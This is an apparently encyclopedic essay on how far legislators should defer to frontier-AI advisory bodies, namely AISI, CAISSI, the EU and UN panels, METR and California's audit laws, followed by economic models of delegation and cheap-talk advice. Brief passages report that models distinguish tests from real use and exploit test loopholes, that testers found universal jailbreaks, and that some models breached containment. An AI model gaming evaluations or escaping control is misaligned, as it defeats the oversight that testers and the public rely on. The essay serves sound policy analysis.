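# Public deference to independent expert advisory bodies on frontier AI safety

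## What deference is and who advises on frontier AI

Since 2023, several governments and the United Nations have set up expert bodies to assess the dangers of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Most of these bodies test, report and warn, but cannot order a company or a government to do anything. Their influence depends on whether ministers, legislators and voters accept their judgment, and people disagree about how far anyone should. Some would let an independent body make technical decisions. Others would have politicians listen to the experts but make the decisions themselves. A third group would trust experts only where a layperson can check certain signs of reliability, and a fourth sees no good reason to defer to experts on AI risk at all.

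An expert body might warn a legislator that a new AI system could help attackers break into a hospital's network. She then has to decide whether to believe the warning and whether to vote for a law based on it. She has no access to the system before its release, and would not know how to test it if she had. Members of a British parliamentary committee were in a similar position on 30 November 2026, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham quoted to them a letter from the country's AI Security Institute on the risk of losing control of AI, as The Straits Times reported in *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

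Testing is hard even for professionals. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, gave the Associated Press an example that appears in La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. An AI agent (a system that carries out a task in many steps without human prompting) books a flight. A tester who looks only at the final booking may conclude that all went well, because only the full record of the agent's steps would show that it made a serious mistake. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a worse problem: models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous capability could go undetected before release. A legislator who wanted to check a warning for herself would have to check the testers' methods as well as their results.

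### The terms

Frontier AI means the most advanced AI systems at a given time, those "at the cutting edge of development", as The Brussels Times puts it. Which systems qualify changes as the technology advances. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, for example, is frontier AI now but may not be in two years. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* reports that the AI Security Institute tested it before its public release. Lawyers need a firmer definition, and the European Union's AI Act refers to "general-purpose" models, which can do a wide variety of tasks, and to a subgroup of them that carry "systemic risk". According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the Act presumes that a model belongs to the subgroup if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. The European Commission can also designate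 a model on other grounds, such as its number of registered users.

Deferring to a body means accepting its judgement because that body made it, without checking the reasons oneself. A legislator who reads an evaluation, follows the argument and agrees because of it has not deferred. Most readers of a technical report defer in part, because they can follow the reasoning from the measurements to the conclusion but have to take the measurements on trust.

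Deference in belief means accepting what an advisory body says as true. In December 2025 the AI Security Institute published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, AI models succeeded at under 9 per cent of apprentice-level cyber security tasks in 2023 and around 50 per cent in 2025. A member of parliament who repeats those figures in a debate without having seen the tasks is deferring to the Institute in belief.

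Deference in action means doing what the body recommends, which requires more than believing its findings. Suppose the institute then urged Parliament to delay the release of any model that passed a certain score. To vote for the delay on the institute's word, the member would have to accept both its facts and its judgment of how much delay a given gain in safety is worth. She could believe every number and still vote against the delay because she weighs the economic cost or the lost medical uses differently.

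Several of the bodies avoid the second kind of deference by design. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* makes no policy recommendations, and neither do Bengio and colleagues, so a legislator who believes their findings still has no instruction to follow. However, the choice of findings and the tone can still push a reader towards a policy. Ireland's representative on the expert panel for the interim safety report of 2024 made this complaint in a short dissent, calling the report's general tone "excessively negative" (quoted in Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024, *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*).

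An advisory body assesses and recommends but cannot compel anyone to act, whereas a regulator has legal power to permit, forbid or penalise. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which La Nación compares with the American AI testers, is a regulator. It crash-tests cars with dummies, publishes the data and sets the standards that manufacturers must meet. The AI testers may test just as carefully, but they have no standard to enforce.

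The last two terms are output and outcome. A body's output is what it produces, such as an evaluation, a warning or a report. An outcome is what happens in the world as a result, such as harm prevented or caused. In 2025, the AI Security Institute's testers reported that the time they needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules, had risen from minutes to several hours between two generations of models. That published figure is an output. An outcome would be the number of criminals who gave up because finding a jailbreak took too long, which nobody has counted.

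### The main bodies

The table gives the position of six bodies at the end of November 2026. The American one, formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

| Body | Who appoints it | Who pays | Access to models | What it publishes | What anyone must do on receiving its advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
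| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | British government | British government, roughly $80 million a year | Before release, where companies (and Washington) agree | Test findings and a regular trends report | Nothing |
| US CAISSI, formerly CAISI | US Commerce Department | US government, $10 million a year | Voluntary arrangements with companies | Has stopped publishing its research | Nothing in law, though it has a part in federal testing before release |
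| EU Scientific Panel, 60 members | European Commission | European Commission, for tasks that its AI Office requests | Company information only through the AI Office | Opinions and recommendations, minus confidential matter | The AI Office must decide on a formal alert within two weeks |
| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 40 members | UN General Assembly, on the Secretary-General's recommendation | Hosted by the United Nations | None of its own | Preliminary report of July 2026, then yearly reports | Nothing |
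| International AI Safety Report and its Expert Advisory Panel | Britain commissioned the chair; governments and international organisations nominate the panel | Britain's AISI and the Canadian institute Mila supply the secretariat | None of its own | Reports in January 2025 and February 2026 | Nothing |
| METR | Nobody outside; a private non-profit | Mainly donations | What each company grants | Evaluations of companies' models | Nothing |

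AISI is a British government research unit under the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests what AI models could do in areas such as cyber attacks, chemistry and biology. Its budget in the table comes from the Associated Press's comparison, which puts CAISSI's $10 million at about one-eighth of the British figure. The institute also needs access to the models, but it has little say over that, as the past few months have shown. In September LBC relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, had withheld its latest model from the institute. By 12 October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had successfully lobbied against a White House ban on British access to the newest American models, and the institute's scientists were testing models including Google's Gemini, according to LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not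 inevitable’, minister warns*.

The access is back, but it still depends on consent. When Narayan announced stronger protections that month, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, pointed out in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". Narayan told companies not to release a system whose risks they cannot control, but for now this is only a request.

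CAISSI does similar work in the United States with far fewer resources. Its director lost the job within days of starting in April, his replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute is now also acting director. The centre also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) describes it as an independent division of the Commerce Department whose officials now informally report to a White House office, an arrangement that worries some critics. In October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report in The Information, a technology news site, of a plan to move three senior officials there outright. Members of Congress can't decide whether to defer to findings they haven't seen, and while the centre publishes none, they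 can learn of them only if its officials brief them in private.

The *International AI Safety Report* is a periodic survey of research. Governments agreed to it at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair it. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its Expert Advisory Panel, which gives technical feedback on drafts but has no vote on the text. Bengio is ultimately responsible for the content. According to the British government's 2024 page on the report's panel and procedures, when experts disagree, the writers should look for consensus and explain where and why the wider field is divided, and they may note dissenting views in the text.

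A reader who defers to the *International AI Safety Report* defers mainly to Bengio and his writing team. Nominees from the many listed countries had a chance to object, which is some reason to trust the report, but their governments have not necessarily endorsed its findings. The writers also study the systems indirectly. Pouget and colleagues noted that the interim edition relied solely on published sources and had no way to include classified or proprietary data, although much of the most recent evidence on frontier models belongs to the companies. Companies do see the drafts, and the industry reviewers of the 2026 edition included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI.

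The UN panel has a wider remit. According to the United Nations' *Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*, the General Assembly established it by resolution on 26 August 2025, its members first met in person in Madrid in April 2026, and they launched their preliminary report on 1 July. The 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and their reports are to inform policy without prescribing it. While the UN was still negotiating over such a panel, Pouget and colleagues recommended a body closer to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, where government representatives approve the summary of each report line by line. This approval is slow (a full cycle takes five to seven years) and can weaken the text, but governments find it harder to disown a summary their own delegates have approved. The UN chose independent experts instead, so its panel can report faster, but no member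 state has committed itself to the contents of its reports.

The people involved in these bodies overlap. Corriere Comunicazioni's *AI Act, enforcement affidato agli esperti* lists the EU panel's members, who include Bengio; Maksym Andriushchenko, who led a chapter of the 2026 safety report; Charlotte Stix, who belonged to its writing group; and Fredrik Heintz, one of its senior advisers. This is not improper, as the field is small and governments want the people who know it. But if the EU panel and the *International AI Safety Report* agree, a legislator should count that as somewhat less than two separate opinions.

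METR, the private body in the table, is a non-governmental research non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests companies' models for dangerous capabilities. It still counts as an advisory body here because it assesses models but has no power to compel companies. Its position is weaker than AISI's in that it has no state to lobby for access on its behalf. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have both been promoting the work of independent evaluators, but La Nación notes that the companies can limit these evaluators' access and dispense with their evaluations. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) goes further, arguing that safety claims about AI rest entirely on tests by the companies themselves or by vendors they choose. That seems a fair description of the private part of the field, but "entirely" is too strong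 overall, since AISI tested GPT-6 Astra and is not a company's vendor.

### Bodies between adviser and regulator

The EU's Scientific Panel does not fit neatly into either category. The European Commission announced the panel's appointment on 1 June 2026 in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Its 60 members serve two-year terms, and none may work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They advise the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The panel can start a legal procedure inside a regulator that can impose fines and take models off the market, though it can do neither itself. No other body in the table has an equivalent power.

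The panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure. At least a simple majority of the members, which is 31 on a panel of 60, must vote for the alert. The AI Office then has two weeks to evaluate the alert and decide whether to close it or begin using its powers to demand information from the company, evaluate the model and request measures such as restrictions on it. It must inform the AI Board, where the member states sit, before it begins to use these powers. An alert can also lead the Commission to designate the model as one with systemic risk, which requires its provider to assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents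 and meet cybersecurity requirements.

The panel's judgement never binds the regulator. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, which reproduces the text of the Act, the Commission "may" exercise its powers after an alert, and it may decline to do so even if the alert was unanimous. The panel has gained a right to a decision, which is weaker than a duty to respond, under which a government must either follow advice or publish its reasons for not doing so. The regulation does not require reasons for closing an alert, though it does require them for a lesser matter, the refusal of a request for information. The decision can also take longer than two weeks, because that period starts only on receipt of a complete alert and the AI Office may ask for more material first. The list of documents that the panel's secretariat must publish covers opinions and recommendations, with exceptions for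 trade secrets and the Union's strategic interests, but does not mention alerts by name. A member of the European Parliament might therefore struggle to find out that the panel had issued an alert, let alone why the Commission had not acted on it.

The panel also depends on the regulator for access to evidence. If a task requires a company's internal documents, the member in charge of it, the rapporteur, needs the support of a third of the panel, or 20 members. The rapporteur must then show that the work cannot proceed without the documents and that the request is no broader than necessary. The AI Office weighs this against the company's trade secrets, and if it agrees, the Commission sends the request. Only the rapporteur and the other members working on the task may read the documents, and only for a limited time. When voting on any resulting alert, the rest of the panel would presumably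 have to defer to what those colleagues could tell them.

The European Commission may appoint an individual panel member to go beyond advising and evaluate a model on its behalf, under its authority as a regulator. It must then consider whether the appointment would compromise any of the expert's existing panel tasks and, if so, reassign them.

So far the panel has exerted influence through ordinary cooperation. After a special meeting on 9 October, its members contributed questions to the requests for information that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent incidents in which AI models escaped control. Because a regulator sent them, these questions were harder to ignore than if they had come from a group of professors. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the AI Office asked the companies to report every instance in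 which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed since.

CAISSI also falls between the types, but for a different reason. It has no statutory power over releases, but CNA reports that it plays a role in the administration's framework for testing frontier systems before deployment. If the White House came to expect a satisfactory result before a launch, a company might treat the centre's opinion as permission, even though the law does not require it. The administration does not currently seem to be moving in that direction. In September, President Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and his administration has not said how it will monitor them.

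Private evaluators could also move towards official status. The EU's AI Office has held a workshop on how qualified and independent outside testers of the riskiest models should be, and published the results as the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. If regulators began to rely on approved testers, a finding by a group such as METR would carry legal weight it lacks today, and who chose and paid the tester would matter much more.

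## The case for delegating technical decisions to an independent body

None of the bodies in the table can stop a company from releasing a model. Delegation means transferring a decision from elected politicians to another body, and its supporters would give the power to block a release to one of these bodies or to a new authority. The usual precedent is monetary policy. In Britain, politicians set an inflation target and the Bank of England sets interest rates to meet it. Similarly, Parliament could decide how much risk from AI to accept, and an AI authority could decide which models exceed that limit.

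Experts may know more than politicians, but that alone doesn't justify delegation, because a minister can hire experts and follow their advice without giving up any power. The stronger argument, which economists worked out in the 2000s with central banks and utility regulators in mind, is about incentives. An official and a politician with the same information and talent may still behave differently, because the official has to impress other professionals and the politician has to win elections.

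### The wish to look able

The economists Alesina and Tabellini (2007), in *Bureaucrats or Politicians?*, imagine a society that must give a single policy task either to an elected politician or to an appointed official. The result depends on two things:

y = θ + a

Here y is the policy outcome, θ is the policymaker's ability and a is effort. Ability varies around a known average, with variance σθ². Each extra unit of effort is more burdensome to the policymaker than the last. Society first decides who gets the task. The policymaker then chooses how much effort to make, without yet knowing his or her own ability. Finally, everyone sees the outcome and the policymaker gets a reward, but nobody else can tell how much of the outcome came from ability and how much from effort.

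If society could write a contract that paid for results, delegating to an official would always be the better choice. Alesina and Tabellini rule out such contracts because public policy usually has many goals that are hard to measure. Politicians and officials therefore work for rewards that are less closely tied to results. The politician wants re-election, while the official has career concerns, meaning a wish to appear competent to those who decide his or her future, such as professional peers and later employers. Pride would have the same effect, as when a retired central banker still cares what people think of his record.

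Voters compare the politician with an average replacement, so he or she gains nothing from doing more than it takes to match that replacement. The official, by contrast, gains from every improvement in reputation.

Now suppose that luck also affects the outcome, with variance σε². Observers who see a good result will credit the official with only a fraction of it:

β = σθ² / (σθ² + σε²)

The official works until one more unit of effort would cost more than β. For the politician, the equivalent figure reflects how much a little extra effort improves the chance of re-election:

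1 / √(2π(σθ² + σε²))

When people differ more in ability, β rises. A good result is then better evidence of ability, so the official gains more from producing one. The politician's figure falls because the election depends more on ability and less on effort. In the example below, luck has a variance of 1 and the disutility of effort a is a²/2, so each policymaker's effort equals the figure from the formula.

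| Spread of ability (standard deviation) | Official's effort | Politician's effort |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.18 |

Only the pattern matters here, because the exact crossing point depends on the values of office and reputation, which the model sets to 1.

The formal proposition is about uncertainty over ability, although people often summarise it as "delegate when ability matters more than effort". That summary comes from a footnote where a constant K multiplies ability. As K grows, the official works harder and the politician less hard. Technical tasks tend to meet both conditions. Anyone can do a simple task, but a hard one may call for several talents, and people's overall ability then varies more. Alesina and Tabellini add that professional peers can judge technical work better than voters can, which gives the official another reason to do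 it well.

Testing a frontier model seems to fit this description. Few people can do it, and a poor tester can miss what a good one finds, as Kapoor's example of the flight-booking agent showed. The argument requires only that officials care more than politicians about looking clever, not that they are cleverer or more public-spirited. But it would justify rather too much delegation. Foreign policy also takes rare ability, so the same reasoning implies that officials should run it, yet politicians often do, as Alesina and Tabellini acknowledge.

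### Lobbies, deadlines and losers

To explain cases like foreign policy, the second part of *Bureaucrats or politicians?* (Alesina and Tabellini, 2008) gives the policymaker more than one task. Much of the reasoning was already in a 2004 draft, which covers both parts.

When a small, organised group has a lot at stake in a decision, officials are more likely than politicians to serve the public instead of the group, provided the courts work well. Bribing either is illegal, but the group can legally give a politician a campaign contribution, so the official is harder to buy. Where the courts work badly, the group can bribe either, and the official's advantage disappears. Alesina and Tabellini concede in a footnote that an industry can also offer officials well-paid jobs after they leave office. This matters for AI because the companies being tested are also among the most likely employers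 of the people who can test them.

Officials also do better with policies whose drawbacks come before their benefits, as is usually the case with safety precautions. They often serve for longer than an electoral cycle and may be blamed later for a short-sighted policy, whereas a politician has to win the next election. Delegation can also help with time inconsistency, where a government has good reason to announce a policy and later has good reason to abandon it. For example, a government might promise to block dangerous models, then relent when a popular one is ready for sale. An official with a narrow mandate to enforce the promise has less reason to relent.

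The evidence for short-termism is weaker than the theory. Alesina and Tabellini cite Besley and Coate's finding that American states with elected utility regulators had lower electricity prices than states with appointed ones. They suggest that the low prices probably reduced investment, which would make the elected regulators short-sighted. But the price difference could also have arisen because appointed regulators were too friendly to the electricity companies.

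Politicians have the advantage when the public may change its mind. A legislature has to write an official's mandate in advance and can't provide for every contingency, so it sets the goal voters will probably want, and the official puts all his or her effort into that goal. If voters turn out to want a different one, that effort was misdirected, whereas a politician would have noticed and changed course. One remedy is for politicians to restate the goal from time to time and leave the means to officials, as they do with the Bank of England's inflation target.

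Politicians are also better at compensating people who lose from a policy. An official told to build the best possible highway has no reason to pay the owners of the land beside it, and may not have the authority to. A politician who needs the owners' votes can arrange compensation. Similarly, an AI authority that held back a model could do little for the hospitals or businesses that had planned to use it.

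### Pandering

In Alesina and Tabellini's basic model, with one task and no lobby, the politician may be lazy but has no reason to do the wrong thing on purpose. *The Politician and the Judge*, a 2004 paper by Maskin and Tirole, models a politician who sometimes has one. In each of two periods, the office-holder chooses between two options and knows which is better. The popular option is the better one with probability p, which is at least one half. With probability π, also at least one half, the office-holder shares the public's interests, and otherwise prefers the worse option. Office-holders want to stay in office, but they also want to leave a legacy by doing what they believe in.

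Maskin and Tirole's model compares decisions made by referendum, by a politician who faces an election between the model's two periods, and by a "judge", their term for any official who keeps the post whatever they decide. An appointed regulator can count as a judge. Each correct decision earns society one point.

The referendum yields 2p on average and the judge 2π. A politician who cares more about office than legacy picks the popular option in the first period regardless of the facts, wins re-election and then does as he or she likes. This yields p + π, halfway between the referendum and the judge, so a pandering politician can never be the best choice. If p is 0.6 and π is 0.8, the referendum yields 1.2, the politician 1.4 and the judge 1.6.

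A politician who cares more about legacy acts on conviction. Voters then keep politicians who chose the popular option, which is weak evidence that they share voters' interests, and replace the rest. This raises the politician's score to about 1.63, slightly above the judge's. Even an ambitious politician scores 1.8 if they expect voters to learn before the election whether the decision was right, because choosing correctly is then the safest way to stay in office. The case for the judge therefore depends on voters learning this slowly, and with AI it could take years.

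Finding out which option is better may also take time and money. A judge will investigate whenever the expected benefit of a better-informed choice exceeds that cost, while a politician who intends to pander only needs an opinion poll. Maskin and Tirole conclude that judges or appointed officials may be best placed to make technical decisions. They admit that their model perhaps exaggerates the case, because it assumes that knowing public opinion doesn't help to find the right answer. They also favour judges where a majority might seriously harm a minority.

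There is some similar evidence from American courts. Maskin and Tirole cite work by Besley and Payne, who found that workers file more employment-discrimination charges in states where judges must win re-election. Besley and Payne attribute this to judges' incentives rather than to the kind of person who becomes a judge. This suggests that elections change how judges behave, but not that elected judges decide cases wrongly.

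Even when Maskin and Tirole favour an unelected official, they would give that official less discretion than a politician. Voters can use a politician's choices to decide whether to remove that politician, but this benefit doesn't apply to an official they can't remove. For AI, this supports giving an authority a specific question to answer rather than a general instruction to keep AI safe.

### The most important decisions

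One of Maskin and Tirole's results seems to count against delegation in the cases where its supporters most want it. They conclude that elected politicians should make the most important decisions, such as whether to go to war, because the chance of a large legacy gives politicians less reason to pander. Whether to allow the release of a model that might cause a catastrophe looks like the same sort of decision.

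Maskin and Tirole's derivation does less damage to the case for delegation than their conclusion does. A judge and a politician who doesn't pander are equally likely to get the first decision right, each with probability π. Maskin and Tirole point out that the politician's only advantage comes in the second period, after voters have had a chance to elect someone better. If the first decision leads to a catastrophe, a better successor does little to help.

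The politician may even do worse than the independent body, because the argument assumes that a big decision brings a big legacy. Unlike a president who wins a war, a minister who blocks a dangerous model can't show voters what the decision achieved, and they may remember only that they had to wait for a useful product. The minister could therefore still be tempted to pander, even when the stakes are enormous.

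However, most release decisions aren't all-or-nothing. Companies release new models every few months, and if the first mistakes are survivable, the chance to vote out whoever made them is worth having. Maskin and Tirole's result therefore supports political control over ordinary releases more strongly than over the rare catastrophic one. Many people would still want an elected government to make the catastrophic decision, but for reasons of legitimacy, which Maskin and Tirole don't model.

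### What politicians hand over in practice

The arguments above concern what a society should delegate, but politicians usually make that decision, and they have interests of their own. *Why Do Politicians Delegate?* (Alesina and Tabellini, 2005) uses the same kind of model but lets the politician choose which tasks to delegate. If voters don't mind risk, the choice doesn't affect the election, because voters expect any challenger to make the same choice once in office. The politician can then delegate the tasks that take hard work and keep the ones that bring private benefits.

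The politician also keeps any task that involves dividing money among voters. In a model with three voters, the politician can win a majority by giving half the money to each of two voters and nothing to the third. The voters might have been better off with an official under orders to divide it fairly. India has used both arrangements. An independent Finance Commission and a more political Planning Commission each distributed money to the states. Alesina and Tabellini cite a comparison by Stuti Khemani, who found that the Finance Commission's transfers were more equitable.

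Politicians may prefer to delegate risky decisions so that an official takes the blame when things go wrong, because voters who dislike risk punish bad luck more than they reward good luck. European governments do this when they publicly blame the European Commission for rules that they welcome in private. But risk also makes it harder for voters to spot a lazy politician, which gives politicians a reason to keep risky tasks. According to the 2004 draft, politicians escape the blame only by handing over the whole decision, so a minister who takes advice from AISI but makes the final decision is still responsible if it goes wrong.

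Most politicians have set up advisory bodies on frontier AI instead of delegating decisions to an independent authority, though one might expect them to want to hand over such a risky area of policy. Perhaps voters don't yet blame them for what AI does. Or they may be keeping control for the reason Alesina and Tabellini give for trade policy, which is that competing industries will all pay for favours. AI companies, publishers and chip makers also want different things from government. Both explanations are guesses, but they would lead to different outcomes. If the first is right, a serious accident could make politicians much keener on an independent authority.

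An authority set up so that legislators can avoid blame might not serve the public. *Delegation and accountability* (Fox and Jordan, 2011) models legislators who can make policy themselves or leave it to an expert official, and who think about the next election when they choose. Under some conditions, delegating gives them plausible deniability, and voters can then be better off if the law restricts what legislators may delegate. A legislature may hand a hard question about AI to experts because the experts will answer it better, or because its members don't want to be on record with an answer. Making members vote publicly on the authority's goal would at least leave them responsible for that goal.

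### Does frontier AI meet the conditions?

The case for an independent authority is strongest when legislators can state the goal in advance, someone can judge the authority's performance, the task stays much the same from year to year, and its officials care about their reputation. Monetary policy comes fairly close to meeting all four conditions, but frontier AI meets them only partly.

Almost everyone agrees that AI shouldn't help anyone start an epidemic, but AI safety has no numerical goal equivalent to a central bank's inflation target. The AI Act's computing threshold is at best a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. Legislators could give an authority a clear enough goal by asking it a narrow question, such as whether a model can carry out a particular kind of cyber attack. But whether to release the model is also a question of values.

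Performance is harder still to judge. In Alesina and Tabellini's model, noisy outcomes weaken the official and the politician alike, so they favour neither. In Maskin and Tirole's, poor feedback favours the official. The models differ because they assume different motives. Alesina and Tabellini's official works for a reputation, which depends on others being able to see the results. Maskin and Tirole's official acts on conviction even when nobody can see the results, so the public has to hope that the convictions are sound. If AI testers care mainly about reputation, their peers will have to judge them on their methods, since the outcomes may never be visible. Peers can't do that if the body publishes nothing, as is now the case with CAISSI.

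The assumption that the task is stable fails most clearly. Models have improved so quickly on AISI's cyber tasks that a mandate from 2023 would already look dated. The politics aren't stable either, and the American testing centre has already changed its name once and lost two directors. Legislators could restate the goal every year or two, but the more often and precisely they do so, the less is left for the authority to decide.

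The last condition probably holds, because scientists generally care what other scientists think of them and the field is small enough for reputations to spread. It is less clear that directors who stay only a few months will take the long view that Alesina and Tabellini expect of officials.

On balance, these conditions support a limited form of delegation, in which legislators set the thresholds and an authority decides whether a given model has crossed them. The authority would have secure tenure and would have to publish its methods. The conditions give much less support to letting the authority choose the thresholds as well.

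### Licensed private bodies

The independent body could be private. Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar, has proposed "regulatory markets", in which a government sets the outcomes it wants, licenses private regulators to achieve them, and requires companies to hire one. Competition should push the regulators to find better and cheaper methods, and a private firm may be able to match the salaries that AI companies pay.

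In such a market, however, a regulator needs to appear competent to the government that licenses it and agreeable to the companies that hire it, since they could switch to a rival. The government must therefore be able to identify lenient regulators and withdraw their licences. Judging regulators may be easier than testing the models directly, but it requires some of the same expertise.

California has adopted a weaker version. On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* describes the laws as an attempt to stop AI companies from being the only judges of their own technology. SB 813 lets the state recognise private organisations as Independent Verification Organizations. According to KultureGeek's *Californie*, these organisations must have suitable expertise, use credible methods and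 be independent of the companies they audit. Anthropic and OpenAI supported the laws. Companies would have more reason to object to an auditor that could block a release, but their support doesn't show that the laws are weak.

No developer needs an audit to do business in California, and auditors don't have to seek the state's recognition under SB 813, according to the legal summary in Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. The CBS headline suggests instead that the laws require audits. The compulsory rules are in AB 1405, which requires anyone who sells or conducts an audit of an AI system's compliance with state law to be on a public register from 1 January 2029. Registered auditors may not review their own earlier work, accept an audit in which they have an interest likely to impair their objectivity, or assign anyone who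 was responsible for the subject of the audit at the company within the previous 12 months.

A developer's main incentive to hire an auditor is legal protection, because under one of the laws an audit can help reduce a company's liability for harm done by its AI. A private auditor's opinion could therefore affect a court's decision, which is a modest form of delegation. The prospect of reduced liability also gives companies a reason to prefer lenient auditors, and the rules on independence will have to counteract that.

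The laws as Newsom signed them let a developer release a model that no outside auditor has seen, but he has signalled that he may go further. On 18 September he signed an executive order that brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year and convened experts to recommend stronger laws. Mondaq reports that possible measures under the order include placing verification organisations inside frontier AI companies and developing a government-verified "kill switch" for shutting a system down.

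## The case for taking expert advice and keeping the decision

A legislature can use experts without giving them any power. It hears their findings, weighs them against everything else its voters want, and makes the decision itself. People who prefer this arrangement usually accept that experts know more about AI than politicians do. But a decision about a model also depends on how much risk people will accept in return for cheaper software or faster drug research, and a tester has no special knowledge of that. Voters can also remove a legislator who gets it wrong, but not the head of the AI Security Institute.

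The drawback is that an adviser's only power is its credibility. When a regulator refuses a licence, the company can't sell its product, whether or not anyone believes the regulator's reasons. A minister can ignore an adviser with or without good reason. The case for advice therefore depends on how much a legislator can learn from someone who knows more than she does and may want something slightly different.

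### Why biased advice is vague

Most economic work on this question starts from a model by Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*. Advice in the model is cheap talk, meaning that it costs nothing to give and binds nobody. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, set out the version that economists use most, in which an expert observes a number θ that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For frontier AI, θ could be how strictly the law ought to treat a new model, with 0 for no restrictions and 1 for a ban. The legislature can't see θ. It receives a message from the expert and then chooses an action a. The two sides' losses are:

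Legislature: (a − θ)²

Expert: (a − θ − b)²

The legislature wants an action equal to θ, while the expert wants θ + b. Both know the expert's bias, b. Losses are squared, so a miss twice as large is four times as bad. A positive b could describe testers who are more cautious than the public. Testers who were too friendly to the companies would have a negative b, and the same results would hold with the directions reversed.

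Suppose b is 0.1 and the legislature believes whatever number it hears. An expert who sees 0.5 will report 0.6 to get the policy they want. The legislature can work this out, so it subtracts 0.1 from every report. The expert then reports 0.7, the legislature subtracts 0.2, and before long the legislature can't learn anything from the reports.

Vague messages avoid this problem because they don't let the expert exaggerate slightly. Suppose the expert can say only "low" or "high", with the dividing line at 0.3. If the expert says "low", the legislature knows that θ is between 0 and 0.3 and picks the middle, 0.15. If the expert says "high", it picks 0.65. An expert who sees 0.2 would like an action of 0.3. Saying "low" makes the policy too lenient by 0.15, but saying "high" makes it too strict by 0.35, so the expert tells the truth. The line has to be at 0.3 because an expert who sees exactly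 that value wants 0.4, halfway between the two possible actions.

Crawford and Sobel proved that in equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its behaviour alone, the expert always reveals only which interval θ lies in. In a *Corrigendum*, Kono and Kandori (2021) repaired mistakes in the original proof, and the theorem stands. In the uniform version, each interval must be 4b longer than the one below it, so N intervals fit between 0 and 1 only if 2bN(N − 1) < 1. With a bias b of 0.1, at most two intervals fit, because the left-hand side is 0.4 for two intervals and 1.2 for three.

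The table shows the legislature's average loss under three arrangements. If it ignores the expert, it picks 0.5 every time and loses 1/12, or 0.083. If it delegates fully, the expert picks θ + b every time, which costs the legislature b². The best advice costs:

1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3

where N is the largest number of intervals that fit.

| Bias (b) | Distinct messages | Ignoring the expert | Best advice | Full delegation |
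|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.083 | 0.003 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.083 | 0.016 | 0.0025 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.040 |
| 0.27 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.073 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.090 |

At a bias of 0.1, the best advice uses intervals of length 0.3 and 0.7. The average loss is the sum of the cubed lengths divided by 12, or (0.027 + 0.343)/12 = 0.031. Advice is clearly worth having here, since it removes more than half of the loss from ignorance, but delegation removes almost nine-tenths of that loss.

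### Dessein's challenge

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found that a principal should delegate rather than take advice as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the uncertainty. In the uniform version of the model, delegation beats advice whenever advice can convey any information. If b is the size of the conflict of interest, the expected loss is b² under delegation and b² + 1/48 under advice with two possible messages. With three or more messages, the b² term in the loss from advice is by itself larger than the entire loss from delegation.

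The gap between the losses from advice and delegation is proportionally widest when the expert is nearly unbiased. Cutting the bias from 0.1 to 0.05 divides the loss from delegation by four but only about halves the loss from advice. If AI testers are mostly sensible people who want what the public wants, the model therefore implies that the legislature should let them decide, which is a problem for anyone who defends advice on that ground.

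Once the bias reaches 0.25, the expert can't credibly send even two distinct messages, so the advice conveys nothing. Full delegation is still better than deciding without advice until the bias reaches about 0.29. At 0.3, the legislature's loss is 0.090 if it delegates and 0.083 if it ignores the expert, so it should keep the decision. In this model, a legislature never does best by listening to an expert and deciding for itself.

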